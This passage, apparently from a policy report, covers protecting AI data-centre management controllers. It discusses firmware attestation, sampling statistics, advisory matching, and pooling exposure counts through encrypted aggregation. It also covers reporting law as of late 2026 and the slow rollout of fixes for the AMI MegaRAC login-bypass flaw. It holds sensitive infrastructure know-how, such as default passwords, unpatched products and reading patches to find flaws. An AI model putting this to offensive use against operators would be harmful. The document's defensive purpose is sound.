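SPDM, short for Security Protocol and Data Model, defines the messages for such a check. DMTF, an industry association, publishes the *SPDM Specification*, whose contributors include engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE. The first version appeared in 2019 and version 1.4 in May 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (February 2026) made the specifications an international standard. An AI server contains parts from many makers, and without a common standard an operator would need a separate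 tool for each. NVIDIA's *SPDM* documents the protocol's use in the company's switches for connecting AI chips.

A second standard, NIST SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), sets out how devices should protect their firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. The infected HPE controllers failed at all three, since the attackers changed the firmware, owners had no reliable way to check it, and the normal update didn't restore it. Buyers can use the guidelines as purchasing requirements, which is easier than correcting the problem later because, according to NIST, a device's firmware may rarely or never receive an update during its lifetime.

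Attestation's main limit for counting exposed sites is that it identifies the firmware without showing that it is safe. A device running a flawed version from the supplier will pass every signature check, so the operator still has to check the version against the advisories.

The check also needs a list of correct hashes, which some suppliers don't publish. An operator without one can compare devices with each other. Identical controllers with the same firmware should normally give the same hash, so if 990 out of 1,000 give one hash and ten give another, those ten need a closer look. This comparison would miss a change that an attacker made in the same way to all 1,000, or that was already in all of them when the supplier shipped them.

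As with a signed model file, a hash taken at start-up doesn't detect later changes in memory. SPDM has a message for reporting a changed measurement, but it helps only if the device supports it and measures the part that changed. Settings can also matter as much as firmware. The Open Compute Foundation's attestation specification has requirements for security-related settings and for when to take measurements.

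Finally, some devices will not respond because they are too old, switched off or made without the feature. Much power and cooling equipment probably falls into this group. A controller that relays requests to other components can also block their responses, even if it can't forge them. The operator should record a missing response as unknown and find out the reason.

### How many devices to check

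An operator that can check every device automatically should do so. Sampling is for slow checks, such as reading firmware from a memory chip. If staff check 300 of 5,000 controllers, chosen at random, and find no affected version, some of the other 4,700 could still be affected.

To see how many, suppose 50 of the 5,000 were affected, or 1%. Each random choice would then have about a 99% chance of missing them. The chance of missing them 300 times would be about

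0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or just under 5%.

With more than 50 affected, a clean sample would be even less likely. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1%, or 50 controllers, are affected. (An exact calculation, which accounts for choosing each controller at most once, gives 48.) Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get the same limit (3 ÷ 300 = 1%).

Whether this is good enough depends on the attacker's goal. A limit of 50 may be acceptable if the attacker has to stop most of the site. If one controller is enough to copy a model, the operator needs to know that none is affected. To be 95% sure of finding a single affected controller, staff would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000, so checking all of them would take little extra work.

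The calculation is valid only if every controller was equally likely to be selected. Staff may find it convenient to check whole racks, but the devices in a rack are often installed and updated together, so staff learn little more by checking the others after the first.

Suppose the 5,000 controllers are in 100 racks of 50, and a technician forgot to update ten racks, leaving 500 controllers with the old firmware. A random sample of 300 controllers would almost certainly include some of them. If staff instead checked every controller in one randomly chosen rack, they would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even if they checked all 300 controllers in six randomly chosen racks, they would have a 52% chance of missing all ten outdated racks. If each rack is either fully updated or fully outdated, finding no old firmware in six racks shows with 95% confidence only that at most 38 racks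 are outdated. That is up to 1,900 controllers, compared with up to 50 if a random sample of 300 controllers found no old firmware.

A random sample can also include too few devices from a small group. If 400 of the 5,000 are power-shelf controllers, about 24 will be in the sample. Even if all 24 are clean, around 45 of the 400 could still be affected, so the operator should sample each product separately. If a chosen controller doesn't respond, staff should visit it instead of choosing another, because unresponsive devices may be the ones nobody has maintained.

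In their draft, Guo and colleagues say that scanning one of several identical servers may be enough, and that scanning one copy of the software is enough when servers have no disks and all load that copy. This makes sense for the operating system, but controller firmware is stored separately in each device, so an operator has to show that the devices are identical before checking only one.

### Matching versions to advisories

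Version labels can be wrong even when no attacker has tampered with them, for example when a supplier adds a fix to old software without changing its version number. Moore found Intel controller firmware from 2025 whose web service still reported a release from December 2015. A scanner that matched only that label could flag ten years of flaws that the supplier had already fixed. Missing real flaws is a worse error, and it can happen when firmware with a new version number contains an old library.

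The operator can reduce both errors by recording the full build number, release date and hash of the firmware file, then asking the supplier which build has the fix. The supplier should name the model and build in its answer. Advice to "update to the latest version" isn't enough to rule a device out, because the latest version for an older product may not include the fix.

An advisory can also turn out to be wrong. Matrosov and Pagani describe a flaw in how some Supermicro controllers checked new firmware. The researchers got around Supermicro's January 2025 fix and its further fixes from September 2025, and Supermicro issued another set in January 2026. An operator who installed the first fix and marked the flaw as closed would have been wrong for a year. Each result should therefore include the date of the advisory it relies on, so that staff can reopen it if the supplier revises the advisory.

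The last fixes left some of the problem in place. Supermicro didn't replace the keys that sign its firmware for the two boards the researchers discuss. The researchers found that other changes currently prevent someone from reinstalling an older version, but warned that this could become possible again. The operator should record caveats like this beside the result.

The draft overlay says that alerts about high-performance systems may not circulate widely, and advises operators to subscribe to their suppliers' channels. When three companies share a site, each should subscribe to alerts for the equipment it owns and forward any that affect the others.

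### Paths, passwords and protections

A network diagram shows the intended paths. To find out which paths actually exist, staff have to try to connect from the attacker's starting point. In the example, a tester uses an ordinary computer on the office network and tries to open each device's login page. The tester should first open the same page from the management network to confirm that the device is on and the test works. Otherwise, a device that was restarting would look protected.

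The draft overlay recommends an approved gateway to the management network, on a separate path from the one users take. Testers can check both by trying to bypass the gateway. They should also look for controllers that share a server's ordinary network port. One sign is a switch port with two hardware addresses, one for the server and one for its controller. According to Moore, a command run with administrator rights can change which port some controllers use, so an earlier test may no longer be valid.

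Testers also need to check what an attacker who rents a server, or has taken one over, could do from inside it. A server has direct connections to its controller that don't cross the network, and on some products an administrator of the server can use them without the controller's password. A firewall can't block this path, so the hardware owner has to check the setting that turns it off.

Checking for shared credentials means comparing devices across the whole company, because a strong password at one site may also open devices at another. Staff can compare certificates and the keys that devices use to identify themselves. In Moore's internet scan, 13,669 hosts had a private key that also appeared in a published firmware file, and 114 shared a login-service key with another host.

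Updating a controller's firmware doesn't fix a weak password. Of the 694 HPE controllers that Moore's team found still using their factory passwords, 269 ran the last firmware version HPE released for that generation. Most of the 694 were in blade servers, which administrators set up in groups through a shared enclosure, so a single omission could leave many factory passwords unchanged. Resetting the password may not be enough either. On one Huawei controller, Moore found that a default key for a monitoring service still gave administrator access after a reset.

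The operator should record only the protections that break the chain in question, including temporary ones used until a fix is available. Encrypted storage, for example, doesn't stop an attacker who wants to cut the power. Evidence that a protection is in place should come from a test or from the device's current settings, because an update or a replaced board can leave those settings different from what the written policy requires.

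### Having someone else check

People tend to overlook the same device twice, so the final check needs someone who didn't do the original work. The draft by Guo and colleagues says that assessors who know high-performance systems will produce better results. A general auditor may not know that a network card can have its own controller. The assessor also shouldn't come from a supplier whose statements are part of the evidence.

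The assessor should concentrate on devices the operator has ruled out, because nobody else will look at them again. If the assessor repeats 60 randomly chosen checks and finds no mistakes, up to about 5% of the ruled-out results could still be wrong (3 ÷ 60). Even one mistake is a reason to look for its cause, because staff who misread the version number on one device may have done so for every device of that model.

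Repeating a method won't reveal a fault in the method itself. The assessor can test for this by connecting a spare device that runs a version known to be vulnerable and waiting to see whether the operator's process finds it. The spare should be on an isolated part of the network, so the test doesn't create a real weakness.

### Reading the results

This is the completed table for the invented site. "Confirmed exposed" means a device met all four tests. "Ruled out" means there is good evidence that it failed at least one. The status of every other device is unknown.

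| Devices (illustrative) | Total | Confirmed exposed | Ruled out | Unknown | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server controllers, brand North | 2,000 | 40 | 1,920 | 40 | 1,920 attested to a fixed version, 40 had an affected version and answered from the office network, and 40 gave no answer |
| Server controllers, brand South | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | The supplier's statement and the firmware file both show that library L is absent |
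| Network-card controllers | 5,000 | 0 | 300 | 4,700 | A random sample of 300 found no affected version |
| Power-shelf controllers | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | Affected version, but no path from the office network |
| Coolant distribution units | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | The company that made the controllers hasn't replied |
| Spare server boards | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | Affected version, but not connected |
| All devices | 7,884 | 40 | 3,080 | 4,764 | |

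The site is exposed because 40 devices meet every test. It would be misleading to report this as "0.5% of devices", which treats every unknown device as safe, or to count all 4,764 unknown devices as exposed. The sample suggests that at most about 50 network-card controllers are affected, so the highest plausible total is about 40 + 40 + 50 + 24 = 154.

The 24 coolant distribution units should come first among the unknowns. They are the smallest group, but an attacker who controlled them could stop the cooling for whole halls. The landlord can disconnect the units from the office network while it waits for the manufacturer's answer, which would keep this attacker from reaching them whatever the answer is.

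Some of the devices in the "ruled out" column could easily become exposed. The power shelves are safe only from an attacker on the office network, and a contractor with access to the management network might reach all 300. A spare board will become exposed as soon as someone installs it without updating it. The 500 South controllers are the least likely to become exposed, because they don't contain the flawed library.

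The reasons in the table show that the 40 exposed controllers are all brand North, run an affected version, and can be reached from the office network because of a particular firewall rule. The operator can also use this combination to identify which of its other facilities are comparable.

| Other facility (illustrative) | North controllers with an affected version | Same firewall rule | Conclusion |
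|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,000 servers | Yes | Yes | Comparable, so check it first |
| B, 3,000 servers | Yes | No | Not comparable for this attacker, unless a test finds another path |
| C, 2,500 servers | No, it has only South | Yes | Not comparable for the server controllers |
| D, 1,000 servers | Unknown | Yes | Record the versions before deciding |
| E, 12 servers | Yes | Yes | Too small to matter for an interruption, but comparable if the attacker wants to copy a model |

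Facility C is a poor match for this chain, although it has as many servers as the assessed site and could have the same AI chips. Facility A may be the closest match even if it looks quite different from the outside. These answers can change when an unknown is resolved. For example, if C has the same coolant distribution units and their maker confirms that they contain library L, C becomes comparable for an attack on the cooling. Its operator should then test whether the office network can reach those units.

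## Pooling data between operators without revealing weaknesses

An operator that has assessed its own sites still doesn't know how many of its competitors' sites the same exploit chain could reach. Nobody else knows either, because suppliers rarely know which versions their customers run, internet scans miss closed management networks, and governments mostly receive reports of incidents, not of firmware versions.

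An industry-wide count has to combine data from several parties. Operators have reasons not to share theirs, because a list of their outdated sites would help an attacker and might also interest customers, insurers and lawyers.

### Four ways to combine the data

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who must be trusted | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier customer lists | Sales, warranty and update records | Customers to warn, and an upper limit on affected sites | The supplier | Resellers obscure the final location, and the records rarely show installed versions |
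| Information-sharing groups | Warnings and technical details that members choose to send | Alerts, and sometimes rough counts | The group's staff and other members | Members with the worst problems stay silent |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Answers that the law requires | A list of sites, and any totals the regulator publishes | The regulator and everyone with access to its files | One leak exposes every site on the list |
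| Encrypted aggregation | Each operator's numbers, encrypted or split into pieces | Only the totals that members agreed on | The software's authors, and members not to lie or collude | Nobody can spot a wrong number, and a total over few members can expose one of them |

Supplier lists are the quickest to use because the supplier already has contact details for many of its customers. Equipment that connects to the supplier's cloud service may also report its version, which gives a much better count than sales records.

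Information-sharing groups, usually called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in the US, are better at spreading warnings than at counting affected sites. A member that detects an attack sends the details to the group's staff, who can remove the member's name before alerting the others. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a group dedicated to AI, and *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was setting up a new structure for working with industry. But a group that relies on voluntary reports will probably undercount affected sites, since operators with many of them have the most to lose by reporting them.

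Encrypted aggregation removes one reason reluctant operators have for withholding their data, because no staff member, competitor or official sees their figures. It still relies on them choosing to take part, whereas a regulator can compel them to answer.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

One method of encrypted aggregation uses little more than addition. Suppose three operators have 12, 3 and 10 affected sites. Each operator splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two operators.

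| Number (illustrative) | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 12 | 50 | −31 | −7 |
| B's 3 | −20 | 8 | 15 |
| C's 10 | 5 | 40 | −35 |
| Sum that each operator announces | 35 | 17 | −27 |

The three announced sums add up to 35 + 17 − 27 = 25, the correct total. B has seen only one random piece of A's number. Real systems draw the pieces from a far larger range, so a single piece reveals nothing.

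*Reduce to the Max* (2011) builds on this kind of splitting to combine network statistics from many participants. The method assumes that everyone enters correct data, though some participants may secretly work together to learn another's number. In the example, A and B could subtract their 12 and 3 from the total to find C's 10. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because they need only the total and their own numbers.

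### The SCRAM pilot

De Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, tested encrypted pooling on real security data from large companies. Their platform, built at MIT, uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A computation has four steps:

1. The companies agree on the questions and the format of the answers.
2. Each company enters its data on a computer with no network connection, which encrypts them.
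3. A central server adds up the encrypted numbers.
4. The companies use their separate parts of the key to decrypt the totals together.

Six companies took part in the pilot, according to de Castro and colleagues. The first computation counted how many of them had adopted each of 171 security measures. The second linked the financial losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. MIT's announcement, *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* (Conner-Simons, 2020), instead gives seven companies and 50 incidents.

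The largest losses came from failures involving malware, unauthorised network ports and the management of security logs. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them still caused some of these losses. Encryption kept the companies' answers secret but didn't ensure they were accurate. An encrypted count of exposed sites would have the same limitation, so each operator would need to test its sites before reporting a number.

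*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. It could only count and add, staff had to enter data by hand, and it relied on a central entity to combine the keys and the data. One company also formatted its data wrongly, which affected the analysis. Being limited to counting and adding matters least here, because those operations are enough to count affected sites.

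*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* proposed a distributed system for sharing threat intelligence, and Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* (2024) extended the MIT platform with small datasets in mind. In finance, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed using secret totals to monitor risk across the financial system without exposing trade secrets. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes how institutions can calculate their joint risk of loss without showing each other their portfolios. None of these projects pooled data on AI data centres, so operators would have to start with their own trial, perhaps on an old flaw that most of them have patched.

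### An example with ten operators

Ten invented operators want to know how many of their sites have at least one server controller with an affected firmware version. Each enters two numbers, and the system reveals only the bottom row.

| Operator (illustrative) | Affected sites | Total sites |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 25 |
| D | 0 | 20 |
| E | 6 | 15 |
| F | 2 | 12 |
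| G | 1 | 8 |
| H | 5 | 5 |
| I | 0 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 2 |
| All ten | 40 | 160 |

Across the group, a quarter of the sites are affected. Operator A, with 30% of its sites affected, learns that it is doing slightly worse than the group, and Operator B, with 10%, learns that it is doing better. An insurer or government learns how widespread the problem is, but not which sites have it.

#### How a total can expose one member

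Suppose H drops out and the other nine repeat the count a week later. If nothing else has changed, the new total is 35 of 155. Anyone with both totals can subtract the second from the first and find that all five of H's sites are affected, even though each total covered at least nine operators.

Small groups are riskier still. In a group of two, each member can work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total, and any two members of a group of three can find the third's by combining theirs. A minimum group size helps, but the members also need a rule against publishing totals for groups that differ by only one or two operators.

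Even a large group offers no protection if the result is extreme. An attacker who saw a total of 160 out of 160 would know that every site is affected.

The most useful totals are often the most revealing. Analysts would want a separate total for each server platform, because sites with the same platform tend to share flaws. But if only operators G, H and J use a platform, G and H could work out J's number by subtracting their own from the total. Groups this small would be common among AI data centres, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

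The system can add a small random number to each total before revealing it. If the number lies between −3 and 3, a total of 40 is reported as somewhere between 37 and 43, which is still accurate enough for most purposes. Anyone who subtracts the two totals would get between −1 and 11 for H instead of exactly 5. This protection weakens if the group repeats the count many times, because the random numbers average out, so the group has to limit how often it runs the same count.

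#### How definitions spoil the sum

An encrypted total is reliable only if the operators agree on what to count. The next table shows what happens when one operator misunderstands the question.

| One operator's mistake (illustrative) | Affected sites | Total sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| A counts its 100 buildings, 30 of them affected, instead of its 40 campuses | 58 | 220 | 26% |
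| C counts every site that has the product, whatever its version | 55 | 160 | 34% |
| E enters 3,000 affected devices instead of 6 sites | 3,034 | 160 | Impossible |

E's mistake is obvious from the total, but nobody can see who made it. Software on each operator's computer could catch it by rejecting any entry with more affected sites than total sites. C's mistake is harder to catch, because 25 affected sites out of 25 is a possible answer. A's mistake barely changes the share but adds 18 to the number of affected sites.

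D may have entered zero because it hadn't checked its 20 sites, in which case the true total could be anywhere from 40 to 60. Operators should therefore enter a third number, for sites whose status they don't know. They also have to agree that only the company responsible for the affected equipment reports it. Otherwise, the landlord and the tenant of a shared building may both count it.

### The law in December 2026

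In the US, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from public disclosure. A planned rule would require certain critical infrastructure organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Whether an AI data centre has to report will depend on the rule's final wording.

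A separate US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share security information with each other or the government. It limits their liability, restricts how regulators can use the information, and includes an antitrust exemption, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The exemption matters because competitors who exchange data about their sites and suppliers could also use that data to coordinate prices or purchases.

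The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that companies might share less without it. A security executive quoted by Alger (2026) in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* said that some companies did pause their sharing programmes. Congress later restored the protections, but only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035.

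Even with an extension, the act may not cover a pooled count, such as the number of sites with outdated firmware. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the act applies to "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", and such a count might not qualify as either. US operators should therefore take legal advice before they pool this data.

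The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states apply through their own laws, covers companies that provide data centre services to others. These companies must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Notifying the authorities doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. The directive also requires governments to let companies share information about flaws voluntarily.

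EU competition law has no general exemption for this kind of sharing. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat properly aggregated figures as less risky than figures for individual companies, which favours pooling methods that reveal only totals. The UK competition authority's guidance takes a similar approach.

The UK had no minimum cybersecurity requirements for data centres in March 2026, when the government's policy paper *Data centres* set out the planned rules. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce them, but it isn't law yet. It was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Under the bill, operators would have to submit a first report within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. They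 would also have to report some near misses.

The UK rules would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT load, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site only for itself. They define a data centre service as the building with its power, cooling and security systems. At a rented site, the company that reports may therefore be a landlord with no knowledge of the firmware in its tenants' servers. The government has also moved to share information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A worldwide count that relied on UK reports would have to account for that limit.

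Incident reports can produce useful totals. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that EU financial supervisors have published a first annual overview of major technology incidents in their sector. But an operator that has a thousand outdated controllers and has had no incident would normally have nothing to report under any of these rules.

### For and against a mandatory inventory

A mandatory inventory would fill that gap. If every operator had to register its equipment and firmware versions, including those that never join voluntary groups, a regulator could search the list within hours of a new disclosure and warn the affected operators. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) describes the unknown state of computer systems as one of two basic problems in cybersecurity policy, and proposes a single office to collect statistics on harm.

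The work may be manageable because the industry is concentrated. Ten operators earn 80% of the UK sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its running capacity, according to the UK government. Singapore will require licences for its larger sites, about two-thirds of its 70 data centres, under a law passed in October 2026, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

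The main objection is that an attacker who stole the list would know where an exploit chain was likely to work. Attackers who target many sites spend much of their effort finding the right equipment, and the list would spare them that effort. Even a list of equipment with no known flaws is sensitive, because the next flaw disclosed could turn it into a list of targets. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reported that the SCRAM team made a similar argument against trusting a third party with companies' data. Government systems can also be breached. In 2024 CISA disclosed that intruders had broken into its system for chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied any data.

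A regulator could get most of the benefit without holding the full list. Operators would keep detailed inventories in a standard format at their own sites, and the regulator would hold only names, addresses and contacts. When a serious flaw came out, the regulator would require every operator to report within a day or two how many sites had the affected version. The UK bill comes close to this, since operators would register only basic details at first and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could then demand more information or inspect a site.

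Having operators answer a regulator's questions would be slower than searching a central database, and a careless operator could send a wrong answer, so inspectors would have to check some answers against the equipment. The regulator would also hold sensitive answers for a while, unless it collected them through encrypted aggregation. With encrypted aggregation, it would learn only the total and couldn't tell which operators needed help, so that method suits an insurer or a government studying the overall risk better than an agency trying to get flaws fixed.

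## Getting a fix from the supplier to every operator

A supplier can finish a firmware fix months before the last operator is able to install it. Several companies handle the update on its way to a data centre, and each has to adapt, test or approve it. The flaw is often public before the update reaches every operator, so attackers can try to exploit it while some operators are still waiting.

### The companies a fix passes through

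The table shows the usual path for a flaw in a management controller. One company may fill several roles. For example, a large server brand often designs its own boards, and a cloud company may also be the operator.

| Company | What it has to test | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Whether the flaw is real, and in which products | A private report |
| Component supplier, such as AMI | The corrected code, on its own test boards | A new version of the package for its customers |
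| Board maker | Whether that version still runs the board's fans, sensors and power circuits correctly | A build for each board |
| Server brand | The complete server, including recovery from a failed update | A file signed with the brand's key, and a public notice |
| Cloud or colocation company | The signed file, on a few of its own machines | The update, or a warning to customers who own their servers |
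| Operator | The signed file, on a few servers running its own software | A record of the servers it has updated |

Operators can't install AMI's fix directly, mainly because of how updates are signed. AMI can sign the package it sends to a server brand to prove where the code came from, but a controller that checks updates normally accepts only files signed with the brand's key. Each brand therefore has to issue its own signed update. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that server makers must build AMI's fix into their updates and then notify their customers.

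Some servers pass through one more company. Fischer writes in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* that the server seller Thomas-Krenn tests updates itself before offering them. Customers who can't wait can download the newest version from Asus or Supermicro, but without Thomas-Krenn's check that it works on their system.

Large operators can shorten this process by contacting the manufacturer directly. In response to an earlier set of controller flaws, Cloudflare asked Quanta, which makes some of its servers, to check whether the servers' firmware already had the fixes. A small operator is less likely to get a quick answer.

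### The MegaRAC flaw of 2025

CVE-2024-54085 shows how long a fix can take to reach every operator. The flaw, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, lets an attacker bypass the login on a management controller's Redfish interface. The attacker must be able to reach that interface over the network or from the server itself. Once past the login, the attacker controls the server remotely and can install malware, damage the firmware or restart the server endlessly. Eclypsium scored the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10 for controllers on the internet and 9.4 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network.

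Eclypsium found the flaw in late 2024, according to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, and Eclypsium published the technical details a week later. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in three products. It tested the HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI and high-performance computing, on real hardware. It tested the firmware of an Asus server, the RS720A-E11-RS24U, only in emulation, and it only read the code for an ASRock Rack device.

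#### When each brand had a fix

Sources give three different dates for HPE's fix. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates HPE's notice to 11 March, the same day as AMI's. Network World dates the update to 20 March. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates the fixed firmware to 29 January, 41 days before AMI's announcement. The notice date is the best one for measuring the lag, because most customers had no reason to hurry before the notice came out.

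The date of Lenovo's patch is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that Lenovo had already released updates, while Network World dated the patch to 17 April. Lenovo may have published its advisory first and the patch later, since SecurityWeek mentioned only an advisory in March.

Asus's update files were dated 12 to 28 March but appeared on its site only in the week of 24 April. The updates were for four motherboards, not for the server Eclypsium had tested, although TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* reported that Asus had fixed the flaw.

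The other brands' own notices supply the remaining dates:

- Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), dated 25 April, listed the fixed versions but said that customers would be able to download them later.
- NetApp (2025) published a first notice on 28 March. It decided on 15 May not to fix two groups of older products, and added a fix for its StorageGRID storage appliances on 30 July.
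- Siemens' *SSA-446307* (2025) came out on 13 May for an industrial computer. The copy on CISA's site lists every version as affected. Siemens had named a fixed version by its update of 12 August.

| Product | Date of the fix | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| HPE Cray XD670 | 11 March (notice) | 0 |
| Lenovo servers | 17 April | 37 |
| Four Asus motherboards | Week of 24 April | About 42 |
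| Gigabyte servers and motherboards | After 25 April | More than 45 |
| NetApp StorageGRID | 30 July | 141 |
| Siemens SIMATIC IPC RS-828A | By 12 August | At most 154 |
| Older NetApp HCI products | Never | No fix |
| Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U and the ASRock Rack device | No date found | Unknown |

Among the five brands with a date or an upper limit, the median lag was about six weeks and the longest was about five months. The true average is probably longer, because the table leaves out brands that published nothing.

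How quickly a brand released past fixes is a poor guide to how quickly it will release the next one. Gigabyte's *Firmware Update for Security Vulnerabilities Associated with AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller* (2022) and its 2023 notice of the same title each offered new firmware eight days after Eclypsium disclosed a set of AMI flaws. In 2025, Gigabyte took 38 days from Eclypsium's report to publish a notice, and it had still not released the firmware.

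An AI data centre that buys from several brands can't fix all its equipment until the slowest brand releases its fix. A site with HPE's AI servers and NetApp's StorageGRID appliances on one management network could have fixed the servers on the first day, but not the storage until July.

#### Working out which products needed it

AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of its package, but manufacturers numbered their own fixed firmware differently, so operators couldn't just search their inventories for AMI's version numbers. HPE's fixed version was 1.19, Siemens's was 1.1.13, and Gigabyte had four, depending on the management chip and the type of board.

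Lists of AMI's customers were misleading too. SecurityWeek included Dell among the makers with AMI controllers, but Dell told customers that its servers weren't affected because they use Dell's own controller. Network World listed Supermicro as a MegaRAC user, but Fischer says Supermicro-based systems don't have the flaw. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) covers only a different flaw, in start-up firmware, so it is weaker evidence than a plain statement that the controllers are safe.

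NetApp revised its list of affected products as its engineers checked them. On 4 April, a week after the first notice, it added eight StorageGRID models, and on 23 April it cleared four of them. A customer who read only the first notice would have missed the other four. By the end of June, The Stack was listing eight affected brands, including Blackcore, which the first reports hadn't mentioned.

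#### Exploitation and the federal deadline

On 25 June 2025, 106 days after AMI's fix, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July, three weeks later, to apply the supplier's protections or stop using the product, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

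NetApp released the StorageGRID fix two weeks after that deadline. Agencies with those appliances could still comply, because NetApp had told customers to unplug the controller's network port or put it behind a firewall.

Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the internet that appeared to run MegaRAC. Censys, which sells internet scanning data, identified them by certificates it believed AMI had issued. It couldn't tell which firmware version they ran, so some may already have had the fix. In March, Eclypsium had found only about 1,000 with the search engine Shodan. The difference probably comes from the search methods. Neither company tried to identify AI data centres.

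### Products that no longer get fixes

A supplier's fix doesn't reach operators if the brand has ended support for the product. NetApp marked five older server models "won't fix" and linked to their end-of-support notice. No public evidence suggests that AMI's code couldn't have worked on them. But building, testing and signing an update costs a brand money, and the brand earns little from a product it no longer sells.

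Such products can stay in use for years. One example is HPE's iLO 4 controller, for which Moore identifies version 2.82 as the last firmware HPE shipped. In his company-network sample, 7,816 of the 14,579 HPE controllers that gave out password data for the administrator account (54%) were iLO 4. The share among all HPE controllers could be lower, because newer controllers may be less likely to give out that data. An operator with iLO 4 can be fully up to date and still have no prospect of a fix for the next flaw.

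The owner can then replace the server or protect it in another way. Anyone estimating exposure should count these machines separately, because waiting won't reduce their number.

### Telling many suppliers at once

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the supplier to keep it secret until a set publication date, a period called an embargo. When the flaw is in shared firmware, the component supplier also has to tell its customers during the embargo so that they can prepare their updates. HPE's January file suggests that the company knew about the MegaRAC flaw well before March. The later notices suggest that other brands either heard later or took longer.

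Every company that joins makes a leak more likely. Someone may talk, or an attacker may break into a supplier and read its files. A brand can also reveal the flaw by releasing its update early. If HPE's customers could download version 1.19 in January, an attacker could have too, and would then have had six weeks to compare it with the previous version. The file's January date doesn't prove that customers could download it then, since Asus's files became visible weeks after the dates on them.

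Comparing two versions of firmware can reveal what the supplier changed, and so where the old version is weak. Eclypsium says that attacks are "not challenging to create" once someone has located this flaw, because the firmware files aren't encrypted. Eclypsium found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar one from 2023, and an attacker could have done the same.

Source code can leak too. According to iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware*, Eclypsium began researching AMI's controllers after some of AMI's software leaked. Eclypsium reported what it found, but anyone else with a copy could have looked for the same flaws and not reported them.

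If a supplier fixes a flaw without announcing it, companies that use its code may miss the fix. The Hacker News' *Intel and Lenovo BMCs Contain Unpatched Lighttpd Server Flaw* (2024) describes a flaw in lighttpd, an open-source web server that many controllers contain. Its developers fixed the flaw in August 2018 but published no advisory. AMI's developers overlooked the fix, and the flaw ended up in Intel and Lenovo products. Researchers found it there in 2024, more than five years after the fix.

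#### Early or simultaneous release

Some people argue that each brand should release its fix as soon as it is ready. Customers of the fast brands are then safe sooner, and everyone else at least learns to close off the management network. Early release also puts pressure on slow brands, which may have little reason to hurry while the flaw is secret. And if attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy only hides it from defenders.

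The case for simultaneous release is that attackers can learn from the first fix how to break into every product that doesn't have one yet, which puts customers of slower brands at risk. But if all the brands have to publish together, they have to wait for the slowest one. In the MegaRAC case, HPE's customers might have waited until August for firmware that was ready in January.

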